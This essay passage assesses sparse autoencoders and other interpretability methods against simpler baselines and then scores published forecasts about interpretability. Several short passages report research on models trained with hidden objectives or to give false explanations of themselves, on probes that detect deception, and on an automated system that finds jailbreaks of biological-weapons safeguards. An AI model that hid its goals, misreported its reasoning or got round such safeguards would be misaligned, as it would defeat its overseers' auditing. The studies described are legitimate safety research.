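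These results are not fully independent of DeepMind's, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies, and both relied mainly on the same model and the same family of published SAEs. But a different group, Wu and colleagues, also found that simpler methods outperformed SAEs. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reports that this group tested 500 concepts on a smaller Gemma model, and that four simpler methods detected the concepts better than SAEs did. SAEs also did worse at steering. For example, asking a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge, or training it on suitable answers, worked better than amplifying an SAE item.

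Farrell and colleagues had a negative result on unlearning, making a model forget dangerous knowledge such as how to make biological weapons. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. But a group at Anthropic found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse when its probes used each item's highest activation anywhere in the text. DeepMind's team pointed out that in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, this technique did not consistently beat ordinary probes that could also use the whole text.

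The DeepMind team gave SAEs lower priority because of this combined record, not just its own test. The team didn't consider any single failure strong evidence, since nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs best. But it thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where they beat the baselines.

### Random dictionaries

SAEs had scored well for years on the field's own measures, so their downstream failures raised doubts about those measures. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) applied much the same idea to SAEs that the 2018 checks had applied to saliency maps.

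The researchers began with artificial data, so they knew which directions the SAEs should find. They created 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and produced each data point by adding up about 20 of them. Some directions appeared often and most appeared rarely, as concepts do in real text. They then trained four leading SAE designs, giving each one the correct number of directions and the number active at a time. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

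An SAE can reconstruct data well but recover few of its directions, because some directions are much more common than others. In this data, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all the times a direction is active, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data from those alone and miss nearly all the rare ones. Missing rare directions would be a serious flaw in a safety tool, because a dangerous concept may well be rare.

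In a simpler version, where every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none, so the failure was partly due to particular designs. Directions in this artificial data also appear independently of one another, unlike those in real activations, so the 7–9% does not estimate what share of a language model's concepts an SAE finds.

For real activations, where the true concepts are unknown, the researchers compared fully trained SAEs with deliberately weakened versions. One version had a dictionary of random directions that training could not change, and another could adjust its random directions only slightly. If the usual measures detect real learning, fully trained SAEs should do far better than both. The slightly adjustable version did about as well as the fully trained SAEs. It scored 0.87 against their 0.90 for how well a language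 model could describe its dictionary items, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with single items, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact in a model without disturbing others.

The baseline whose directions could move only "slightly" from their random starting points still had real room to learn. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, but a direction can meet that rule and still have a similarity of 0.6 with some learned concept. The completely random dictionary is a cleaner comparison, and its results were mixed. It explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained SAE, and scored at most 0.62 on changing facts, compared with about 0.73 for the trained SAE. But it matched a trained SAE at detecting concepts with single dictionary items (0.70 each), probably because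 some of its 73,728 random directions matched any given concept by luck. A high score on that measure is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned anything. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

### Did the probing test fit the claim?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that DeepMind's probing experiment did not test the main claims for SAEs. Even if an SAE perfectly broke a model's activations down into concepts that people understand, Marks would not have expected a probe on a few of those concepts to generalise much better than an ordinary probe. Marks thought the experiment tested a different hypothesis, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false no matter how good SAEs are.

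A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's post gave reasons why even a perfect SAE might do worse than an ordinary probe. A concept such as "harmful" or "front-page news" may combine dozens of simpler concepts, while the SAE probe could use only a limited number of features. The model also may not represent the relevant concept at the layer the researchers chose, but an ordinary probe can still combine many weak clues there. Someone who replied agreed that testing several layers would be fairer but doubted that it would change much.

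How far a failed test should change someone's mind depends on how much likelier a good method was to pass than a bad one. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that SAEs find a model's real concepts, and believes that they would win the test 80% of the time if they did and 20% of the time if they didn't. (All these figures are invented.) After a loss, the researcher's estimate should fall to

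$$\frac{0.5\times 0.2}{0.5\times 0.2+0.5\times 0.8}=0.20 .$$

If Marks is right, even SAEs that found the real concepts might win only 30% of the time, and the same loss then lowers the estimate only to $0.35/(0.35+0.40)\approx 0.47$. The DeepMind team partly conceded the point, saying that after seeing the results it was much less sure that even the best possible SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

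Marks still thought the result was bad news. When a method that has nothing to do with interpretability wins, Marks takes it as evidence that the task needs interpretability less than people thought, which counts against the whole field. Marks includes linear probes among these methods when researchers use them only as classifiers and never examine the direction they found. When a rival interpretability method does as well as SAEs, that weakens the case only for SAEs. On this reading, DeepMind's experiment counts more against using interpretability to detect harmful requests than against SAEs in particular.

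A DeepMind researcher replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so a large gap still counts against SAEs, whatever its cause. Both positions are reasonable because they address different questions. The linear probe is the better tool for monitoring, but its better performance is little evidence about whether SAEs describe a model's concepts correctly.

Marks preferred to test methods on tasks where nobody can collect the labelled examples that a probe needs. In one such experiment, a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies had learned to rely on gender. Marks and colleagues used SAE features to remove that reliance without any data that separated gender from profession. Later work showed that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than expected and became less confident that the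 technique would work on harder ones, but still thought the argument for it was sound.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

Peng and colleagues offer a general account of where SAEs fail and succeed. In the failed tests, the researcher starts with a concept, such as sycophancy, and wants to detect it or make a model express it. Probes and prompts do this well. In the successful cases, the researcher does not know the concept and uses an SAE to find candidates, which a probe can't do. For example, Movva and colleagues used SAEs to find which properties of news headlines predict how many readers engage with them. Anthropic researchers used closely related methods to see what a model represents after it has written the first line of a poem.

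Peng and colleagues made this distinction after most of the results were in, so the fact that it fits those results is only weak evidence for it. They also had only two main successes to explain, and some of them had worked on one of the two. The ICML 2026 version, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, keeps the argument, but its title no longer advises against using SAEs on known concepts.

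Some of the evidence supports them. DeepMind's discovery of the question marks was unexpected. But Kantamneni and Engels found similar flaws in their own datasets without SAEs, by looking at which texts an ordinary probe responded to most strongly. They tried this only after Nanda suggested it, and SAEs had made the work considerably easier. In such cases, the advantage of SAEs may be convenience, which matters to researchers but is hard to measure.

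Auditing, which means searching a model for hidden goals or bad behaviour, is the most important use of this kind for safety. In an Anthropic exercise, teams tried to discover a secret objective that colleagues had trained into a model. SAEs could help find it, but Marks later noted that searching the training data by meaning, without looking inside the model, was also a good baseline.

Anthropic has kept using SAEs regardless. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson call them a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour. Researchers there start from a worrying conversation and look for active features that might explain it, such as one for distress or for the model's awareness that someone is testing it. This is difficult in practice because even a short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations, and many concern only grammar or particular words.

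Der and colleagues tried to reduce the clutter by training an SAE on the average activations over a whole turn of conversation. A language model asked which items described a turn more fully chose the new ones 77% of the time. But the new items were less useful for identifying a turn among ten, which succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the standard method. The experiment compared two kinds of SAE, so it provides no evidence that either would work better than simply reading the conversation.

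### The return to single neurons

As recently as June 2025, Peng and colleagues wrote that neurons' mixing of concepts appeared to be a fundamental property of neural networks. That view was the main reason for training SAEs, and several groups challenged it in 2026.

Early in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers are as sparse a basis as SAE items. This means that explaining a behaviour takes no more neurons than SAE items, which come from a dictionary that has to be trained first.

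The challenge that drew the most attention came in October. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the standard example of superposition in 2019, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated neurons for dogs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that he and his colleague Chris Olah misread the circuit, because no later part of the network used the supposed hidden signal. He also knows of no other published circuit of that kind. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share.

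Two projects in 2023 found almost no interpretable neurons in language models. In Anthropic's project, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and Cammarata's project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Using better tools on a modern model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related functions. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one function.

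Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, reached a similar view in November by a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they examined what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron added the name "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron seems to mix unrelated subjects when judged by its inputs, but its output is the same each time. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

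MIT Technology Review reported that Chris Potts of Stanford considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Knowing what each neuron responds to would still not explain how billions of connections between neurons produce an answer.

Model size may also be a problem. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire argued in more technical detail that neurons are sparse and easy to describe. When they kept only about 8% of the neurons in the parts of a model they tested, chosen afresh for each word, the model predicted text only 2.9% worse. A researcher writing as inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for the same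 accuracy fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Someone tracing a single prediction in a large model would therefore have far more neurons to examine, even if every neuron were clear.

The neuron results also challenge only part of the original argument for SAEs. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linsefors expects concepts to share space in the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) but not in the neurons. DeepMind's test used activations from the residual stream. If Linsefors is right, researchers who want to read that stream may still need an SAE or something like it.

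In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. Because neurons need no extra training, they may serve the uses that Peng and colleagues recommend for SAEs with less compute.

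### Several methods on the same test

Most of these studies compared one new method with baselines. In April 2026, *Pando*, by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, compared several methods on a task where the researchers knew the right answer. They trained 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. Each case listed ten facts, for example the car's colour and year, and the rule used between one and four of them.

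A language model then received ten of the copy's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to infer the rule. A second model applied its inferred rule to new cases, and the score was how often the second model's answers matched the copy's decisions.

The researchers worried that a tool might seem useful only because it prompted the copy to reveal what a simple question would have revealed. So they trained some copies to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a confident but false explanation, and some to give no explanation.

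| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The copy's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE items | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When copies explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. Otherwise, only gradients and relevance patching, a refinement of the same idea, helped reliably. SAE items, the logit lens (which translates intermediate activations into words) and circuit tracing (which follows how internal features influence one another) made no reliable difference. Gradients are the oldest of these ideas and were the basis of the plain saliency maps that passed the 2018 checks.

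The gains were modest, at three to five points. A simple program that searched for decision rules consistent with the ten examples, without looking inside the copy, scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5%, though it had the advantage of being told the rule's form. Tools helped more when there was less other evidence. With three example decisions instead of ten, relevance patching added about ten points.

Zhong and colleagues also checked whether the language model had been given good information and failed to use it. They measured how well each tool's raw scores separated the facts that mattered to the rule from those that didn't. Gradient methods had an AUC above 0.79, while SAEs had an AUC of about 0.50, which is no better than chance, so the SAE output carried no usable information about which facts the copy used to decide.

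The test may also have put SAEs at a disadvantage because the researchers used published SAEs, made before the copies learned their rules. The dictionaries may therefore have lacked items for what the copies had learned. Refitting the SAEs had helped in DeepMind's experiment. The copies were also far smaller, and their rules far simpler, than anything an auditor would face in practice. Zhong and colleagues think this makes the failures more worrying, since real cases should be harder. But a tool built to find meaningful concepts in a large model might also benefit less than other tools from such a simple setting.

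### Reading a failure, and the base rate

A single failed test is evidence about a method only in its current form, on one task, against one baseline. Neurons did badly on tests of readability in 2023, and most of the field moved on. Three years later, many neurons look readable, because researchers have better tools and ask a better question about them. The DeepMind team made a similar point about SAEs when it wrote that fundamental and fixable flaws are extremely hard to tell apart.

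Repeated failures can separate these possibilities. If later versions of a method do better on its own measures but no better on the task, as happened with SAEs in the 113 datasets, waiting for the next version is a poor plan. If several unrelated methods all lose to the same baseline, the task probably doesn't need interpretability. This seems true of detecting a known property when labelled examples are plentiful, where trained classifiers have usually beaten both SAEs and single neurons. Few of the tests concerned problems that simpler methods can't already solve, so the results don't show that the field as a whole has failed.

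Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models down completely into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) reports that the team now concentrates on work likely to affect safety within about 18 months. The stated reasons include a growing need to investigate misbehaviour in current models. This weakens the shift as evidence against the older agenda, since the team may not think that agenda would have failed.

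A forecaster would like to have a base rate, the share of interpretability methods that beat a strong baseline on a useful task. For SAEs, this can be estimated roughly from the studies described here, which include eight comparisons on tasks where the researcher knew what to look for: harmful requests, the 113 datasets, Wu and colleagues' detection and steering tasks, unlearning, deception, biological misuse and Pando. SAEs won one of the eight, by a small margin. Taken at face value, that result is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 53%.

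Even that range is too narrow, because the comparisons share models, published SAEs and researchers, and so amount to fewer than eight independent tests. The success rate also depends on which results are counted. DeepMind's team mentions another success, by Karvonen and colleagues, but considered its setting rather niche. Including that result and the headline study would make the rate three in ten, while counting the 113 datasets separately would lower it to a few per cent. Nobody has a register of all the comparisons that researchers began, including those they abandoned or never published, so nobody can give a defensible figure for interpretability methods in general.

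There is even less evidence about researchers' foresight. DeepMind's team and Kantamneni and colleagues both wrote down where they thought SAEs might have an advantage, and both were wrong about the direction. They had picked those tasks because they expected them to favour SAEs, so bad luck in the choice of test doesn't easily explain the errors. But the two groups shared members and ideas, so this is closer to one failed forecast than two, and neither account gives a probability that anyone could score.

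## Dated predictions about interpretability and their scores

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, who proposed the five tiers of rigour, published ten predictions, with probabilities, about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would contain. The paper, which applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, came out on 21 May, and Casper judged his predictions the same day.

| What the paper would contain | Probability | Happened | Squared difference |
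|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People look at what activates SAE items and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| 2. Researchers turn hand-picked items up or down while the model runs | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| 3. A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| 4. Fine-tuning through SAE items that beats standard low-cost methods | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| 5. A model run through its SAE loses abilities that the SAE's training data did not cover | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
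| 6. Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data covered | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| 7. Finding and fixing a new fault that the training data did not cover | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| 8. Using an SAE to flag unusual inputs without any examples of them | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| 9. Training the model to withstand disturbances to its SAE items | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| 10. Making arbitrary edits, not ones picked to suit the SAE | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

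All ten forecasts gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%. The squared differences between forecasts and outcomes add up to 0.2226, so the Brier score, their average, is 0.022. Someone who knew only that three of the ten events would happen, and gave all ten a 30% chance, would have scored 0.21.

Casper did better than his own probabilities implied. If they had been exactly right, his expected Brier score would have been 0.104. The chance of all ten forecasts being on the right side of 50% would have been about 25%, assuming the events were independent.

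### A simple rule does as well

Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces Casper's original list of predictions. In a note after the third, Casper wrote that he expected the first three because interpretability papers had done all of them before, and that none of them would show that SAEs could compete with other techniques.

That note contains a forecasting rule, which is that the paper will do only what earlier papers have done. The rule gets all ten predictions right. A forecaster who applied it cautiously, giving 90% to the three familiar items and 10% to the seven new ones, would have had a Brier score of 0.01, less than half of Casper's.

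Casper deserves credit for writing the distinction down beforehand. But applying it requires only some knowledge of the literature, not insight into which new uses of SAEs will work. None of the seven new things happened, so the list could not test that insight.

The predictions also covered only 16 days. Anthropic had presumably finished most of its experiments when Casper made his predictions, so he was guessing what the team had already tried as well as what had worked. He thought, for example, that Anthropic was interested in the ninth item but not working on it. A 20% forecast could mean a 40% chance that the team tried something and a 50% chance that it worked if tried, or a 90% chance of trying and a 22% chance of working. A "no" doesn't show which of these very different opinions about a method was closer to the truth.

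Casper also scored his own predictions. The sixth was that Anthropic would find and fix a harmful behaviour, and he had commented that this would only be useful if it could compete with screening the training data. When he scored the paper, he treated beating other methods as part of the prediction. A commenter asked why the paper's steering examples didn't count as a practical task, and Casper answered that Anthropic had not chosen the edits in advance or compared them with any baseline. That is a reasonable reading, but if he had counted the sixth prediction as a success, his Brier score would have been 0.072, more than three times as high.

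### Did the paper underperform?

Casper used the same probabilities to grade the paper. He gave it $1-p$ points for each thing it did and $-p$ points for each thing it did not do, where $p$ was his probability. The total is the number of successes minus the sum of the probabilities:

$$3-(0.99+0.95+0.80+0.20+0.20+0.25+0.05+0.15+0.10+0.05)=3-3.74=-0.74 .$$

Casper took the negative total as a sign that the paper had fallen short of expectations. But if his probabilities were right and the events independent, the number of successes would have a standard deviation of about 1, so a result 0.74 below the expected number would not be unusual.

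This score also doesn't measure forecasting skill, because it doesn't depend on which predictions came true. Casper could have rearranged his probabilities, giving 5% to the first item and 99% to the last, and his score would still have been −0.74. A forecaster who gave each of the ten items 30% would have scored zero.

His complaint that Anthropic had not compared SAEs with other techniques is a stronger criticism than the score. But one commenter thought it somewhat harsh, arguing that it was important to learn whether the method would work on larger models and that independent researchers could not run that experiment. Only the first prediction came close to covering that question.

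### Two markets

A user of Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, turned Casper's list into a longer forecast. Traders bet on whether anyone would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten items by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. The first three had already happened, so a "yes" required five of the other seven.

The market had 18 traders and resolved "no" on 2 June 2025. Its creator presumed that the eight had not happened and briefly invited anyone who disagreed to make the case. That is a sensible way to settle a play-money question, but it is not an item-by-item review. The total could have been anywhere from three to seven, so SAEs could have gained four new uses that year without changing the result.

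An earlier copy of the market's page showed a price of 16%. If the seven remaining items were independent and equally likely, each would need about a 45% chance of success for the chance of at least five successes to be 16%. Casper had given them between 5% and 25%, although only for a single paper. The traders may have been more optimistic than Casper, or have expected the successes to be correlated. They may also not have bothered to correct the price, since pushing it from 16% to 3% ties up play money for months for a small gain.

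The other market covered a broader question that Neel Nanda had posted on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The question was whether, within a year, someone would use SAEs or a similar technique on a downstream task and beat the baselines. When Casper described it in October 2024, the forecast stood at 63%. He thought this surprisingly low and said he would bet on a higher figure. It is unclear how the question resolved, so neither the 63% nor Casper's opinion has a score.

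### Casper's second set

In the same post, Casper made eight new predictions about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. He did not know enough about the three companies' work to tell them apart, so he used the same probabilities for all of them. This time every item explicitly required SAEs to compete with suitable baselines. Most of the items resemble ones from May:

| Use of SAEs in the next paper | Closest item in May 2024 | October 2024 |
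|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data covered | 25% | 60% |
| Finding new inputs that exploit the model | none | 20% |
| Detecting anomalies | 15% | 20% |
| Fixing a harmful behaviour that the training data did not cover | 5% | 15% |
| Fine-tuning through SAE items | 20% | 15% |
| Making arbitrary edits | 5% | 15% |
| Adversarial attacks or training on SAE items | 10% | 10% |
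| Making a model robust to harmful behaviours that the training data did not cover | 20% | 10% |

Casper's probabilities for the seven new items on the May list added up to 100%, so he expected one to happen, but none did. In October the total was 165%. Although the criteria were stricter, he had become more optimistic, mainly because he thought interpretability might be close to practical use. He had been impressed, for instance, by work that used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender.

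These numbers also help explain why 63% looked low to him. If the eight events were independent, the chance of at least one would be

$$1-(0.40\times0.80^2\times0.85^3\times0.90^2)\approx 0.87 .$$

If the items tended to happen together, the chance would be lower, but still at least the 60% he gave the first item alone. The Metaculus question covered a whole year of papers and many more tasks, so its probability should have been even higher.

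A member of DeepMind's interpretability team objected that "the next paper" was a very fragile criterion. If the team had a good result on any one of the eight, it would probably write a paper about it instead of waiting for more. It might also publish a negative result, a purely scientific study or a use not on the list. The team member therefore thought the probabilities should add up to well under 100%, and recommended asking what would happen by a fixed date.

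Casper replied that 1.65 successes in the next paper did match his expectations. As a partial concession, he promised not to complain if the paper did only one thing but did it very well. Another commenter suggested that he must have meant the next *big* paper, which would be less likely to report a small or negative result. That reading would make the criterion depend on what counts as big.

The problem arose two weeks after Casper's post, when Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported a case study on turning SAE features up and down to reduce social bias. If that counted as the next SAE paper, its topic alone would have settled several of the predictions, including the one about detecting anomalies, and excluding it would have required an explanation.

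It is unclear whether Casper scored the second set. In March 2025 he posted a follow-up as scasper, titled *A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability*. The title suggests that he saw some progress, but it doesn't show whether any of the eight predictions came true. SAEs' poor results on downstream tasks don't show this either, because the predictions were about particular papers.

### What research leaders predicted

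Casper is unusual in having given probabilities at all. People who run interpretability programmes have mostly published goals and general expectations.

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had a goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The statement gives a date but little else that would help to score it. "By 2027" could mean before the year begins, which is less than a month away, or before it ends. Nobody has a list of a model's problems, so we can't tell when a method detects most of them. The statement is also a goal rather than a forecast, and a company can reasonably aim for something it expects to miss.

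Current work suggests that the field has not reached this point. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that researchers urgently need to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques for monitoring a model's activations. In November Barez and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the critical failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

Amodei's goal also did not specify which models it covered, and newer models may be harder to check. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so someone who reads only what it writes may miss more. Tools that could detect most problems in the models of 2025 might not be enough for this one.

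Amodei's other prediction, that we will have a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, is still open. It cannot fail before 2030, and the range makes it unclear whether the deadline is 2030 or 2035.

Chris Olah's forecast is harder still to judge. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for July 2024, he wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the field's most important problem, followed by how to get from understandable pieces to an understanding of a whole model. He thought researchers had since made very significant progress on superposition, and he saw five further hurdles. He was optimistic about these because few people had worked on them and researchers could attack them in parallel, while superposition had often blocked everything that depended on it. Two months earlier, he had told a reporter that what had seemed scariest no longer looked like a roadblock.

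In the same update, Olah gave a reason for doubt. Some of the 13 million features in an SAE represented San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also give information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred such places, the model may have at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found. Olah thought it might be practically impossible to find the rarest ones.

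More than two years later, people can still disagree about whether Olah was right. Researchers did scale SAEs up, as he had hoped, but SAEs have often lost to simpler methods since then. Some researchers also now doubt that neurons mix concepts as much as he had believed. If they are right, superposition in neurons was a smaller obstacle than it seemed, rather than one that researchers have overcome. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes DeepMind's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in 2025, and Anthropic's team has made a similar shift. Olah gave no date or probability for clearing the hurdles, so none of this counts as a miss.

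On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a much clearer goal for a different kind of safety work, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). By 1 January 2027, it wanted a system that could find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons (jailbreaks) at least as well as the combined participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find faults. The company declared the goal complete on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological safeguards that ran from April to September.

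This goal has a specific task, baseline and date, so an outsider can follow what happened. But no one can calculate a Brier score for it, because Anthropic expressed only "moderate confidence", which could mean 50% or 75%. Anthropic also judged the result itself.

### What eleven answers can show

Casper's ten predictions and the Manifold market make eleven resolved questions, all about SAEs and ten about a single paper. Those ten were not independent, because one decision by Anthropic to test SAEs against other techniques could have changed several answers at once. Even with ten independent questions, a perfect record would be compatible with a true accuracy as low as 69%.

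Casper also chose which events to predict and when, and he mentions having been wrong about interpretability before. Researchers who expect to do badly may never publish their forecasts, and people are more likely to remember a prediction that came true. The record is therefore weak evidence about Casper's foresight and almost no evidence about how well interpretability researchers in general can forecast.

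A useful record would have to be much larger. Suppose a researcher picks the winner of a comparison 70% of the time. A test would need about 40 independent questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this researcher from someone who guesses. It would need more if the questions share models, datasets or methods.

### Writing a question that someone can score

"Will SAEs be useful by 2027?" has a date but no resolution criterion. A better version might read as follows:

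> By 1 July 2027, will a classifier that uses at most 20 features from a named SAE detect harmful requests in a named dataset better than a linear probe, a small fine-tuned model and a prompted language model? Each method's score is its average AUC over five training runs, and the SAE classifier must beat the best of the other three by at least 0.01. An engineer who developed none of the methods will run the test, with equal time to tune each one on separate data. The question is void if nobody has run the test by the deadline.

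Naming the baselines matters because a result can reverse when the baselines improve. Kantamneni and Engels first published their work on SAE probes under a title that answered "What is it good for?" with "Absolutely something!". They later changed the title and described their results as substantially more negative. A question about whether SAE probes beat "baselines" could have resolved "yes" on the first version and "no" on the second. Such a question should therefore also specify the tuning time and which version of a result counts.

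The dataset should be hard enough that a method can beat the baselines by the required lead. DeepMind's linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on unfamiliar harmful requests, so no method could have beaten it by 0.01 there. The organisers can run the baselines first and choose a task on which the baselines make a fair number of mistakes. They can also measure how much scores vary between runs and set the required lead above that.

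A forecast also can't be scored unless someone runs the test. *Do Anthropic's training updates make SAE features as interpretable?*, another Manifold market, named three models and a published procedure, and accepted a significance level of 10% because 5% had proved hard to reach. It was more precise than most such questions, but it depended on someone choosing to run the test. It had only two traders and stood at 50%. A research group that wants to learn from a forecast should reserve staff and computing time for the test before asking for predictions.

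When this is impossible, it helps to estimate separately how likely someone is to run the test and how likely the method is to win if they do. Estimates of 50% and 40%, for example, imply a 20% chance of a published win. If nobody runs the test, only the first estimate is scored. A single forecast of 20% would have scored well in that case, even though the method was never tested.

One win on one dataset would be weak evidence that a method is generally useful, so the questions should cover several tasks. A commenter on *downstream applications as validation of interpretability* suggested that each further application adds less evidence, and that past some number, a framework's elegance reveals more about its broad usefulness than another application does. This is a reason to choose varied tasks rather than ten versions of the same classification problem. Some should be tasks that no interpretability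 method has done before but that one has a realistic chance of doing, because otherwise the rule that worked on Casper's list will work again.

The forum LessWrong links DeepMind's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* to a prediction market on whether it will rank among the site's top fifty posts for 2025. The question will have a clear answer, but that answer will depend on what readers think of the post, not on whether the team's approach works.

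Before the test begins, forecasters should state a probability, a short reason and the size of the lead they expect. The organisers should publish the full list of questions at the same time, so nobody can later drop the failures. If the same people answer a few dozen questions, their scores will start to show whose judgement improves on the base rate.

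## Premortems: the procedure and the experiments on it

A record of scored forecasts takes years to build, and a team that is about to start a project would like better judgement now. Many organisations use a premortem, an exercise in which a team assumes that its plan has failed and writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a typical session:

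1. Briefing. The team hears the plan.
2. Failure. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Writing alone. For a few minutes, each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep quiet about to avoid giving offence.
4. Sharing. Each person in turn, starting with the project manager, reads out one new reason, and the group continues until it has recorded them all.
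5. Revision. The project manager goes through the list afterwards and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Anecdote's *The PreMortem* quotes a longer version of the script, in which the leader pretends to see the fiasco in a crystal ball. The trade publication Process Excellence Network advises teams to deal with the two or three most serious problems first and hold another meeting about the rest.

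### Why it might work

In a premortem, people assume that a failure has happened and have to explain it. In an ordinary critique, they discuss what might go wrong and can dismiss a problem as unlikely. Klein expects people to find more reasons for a failure when they treat it as certain.

The exercise is also meant to make dissent safe. People who doubt a plan often stay silent because they don't want to seem disloyal. In a premortem, the leader asks everyone to explain a failure, so someone who names a problem is, in Klein's words, "pulling in the same direction as everyone else".

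Klein describes a team preparing algorithms for military planners. One member, who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting, pointed out in the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. The team adopted it, and the project succeeded. But Klein chose this example, and nobody knows whether asking directly for objections would have uncovered the same problem.

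In another of Klein's examples, a senior executive suggested that a research project had "failed" because the team ran out of time to prepare a business case before a company review. Nobody had mentioned time limits during the 90-minute kickoff meeting, and the project manager quickly changed the plan. The premortem helped the team find a scheduling problem, which is useful but different from foreseeing whether the research itself will work.

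Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who ran premortems in government, warn of two disadvantages. News of the session may leak and weaken support for the plan. Participants may also use the exercise to remove every risk, and a plan with little risk may offer little benefit. To avoid these problems, Miller and Rosenblum met quietly with a trusted group and kept no written record. This probably helps people speak freely, but without a record nobody can check later which warnings were right.

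### The claim of a 30% improvement

Klein supports the method with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that prospective hindsight, explaining an imagined outcome as if it had happened, makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes.

According to Collins, in *The premortem*, Mitchell and colleagues found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. The study did not assess the quality of those reasons, including whether they were correct.

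Whether the researchers described the event as certain also mattered more than whether they set it in the past or the future, despite the name "prospective hindsight". Explanations of events described as certain were longer and relied more on specific episodes. A leader who says "this project will fail, so tell me why" may therefore get as much from a team as one who pretends to look back from next year.

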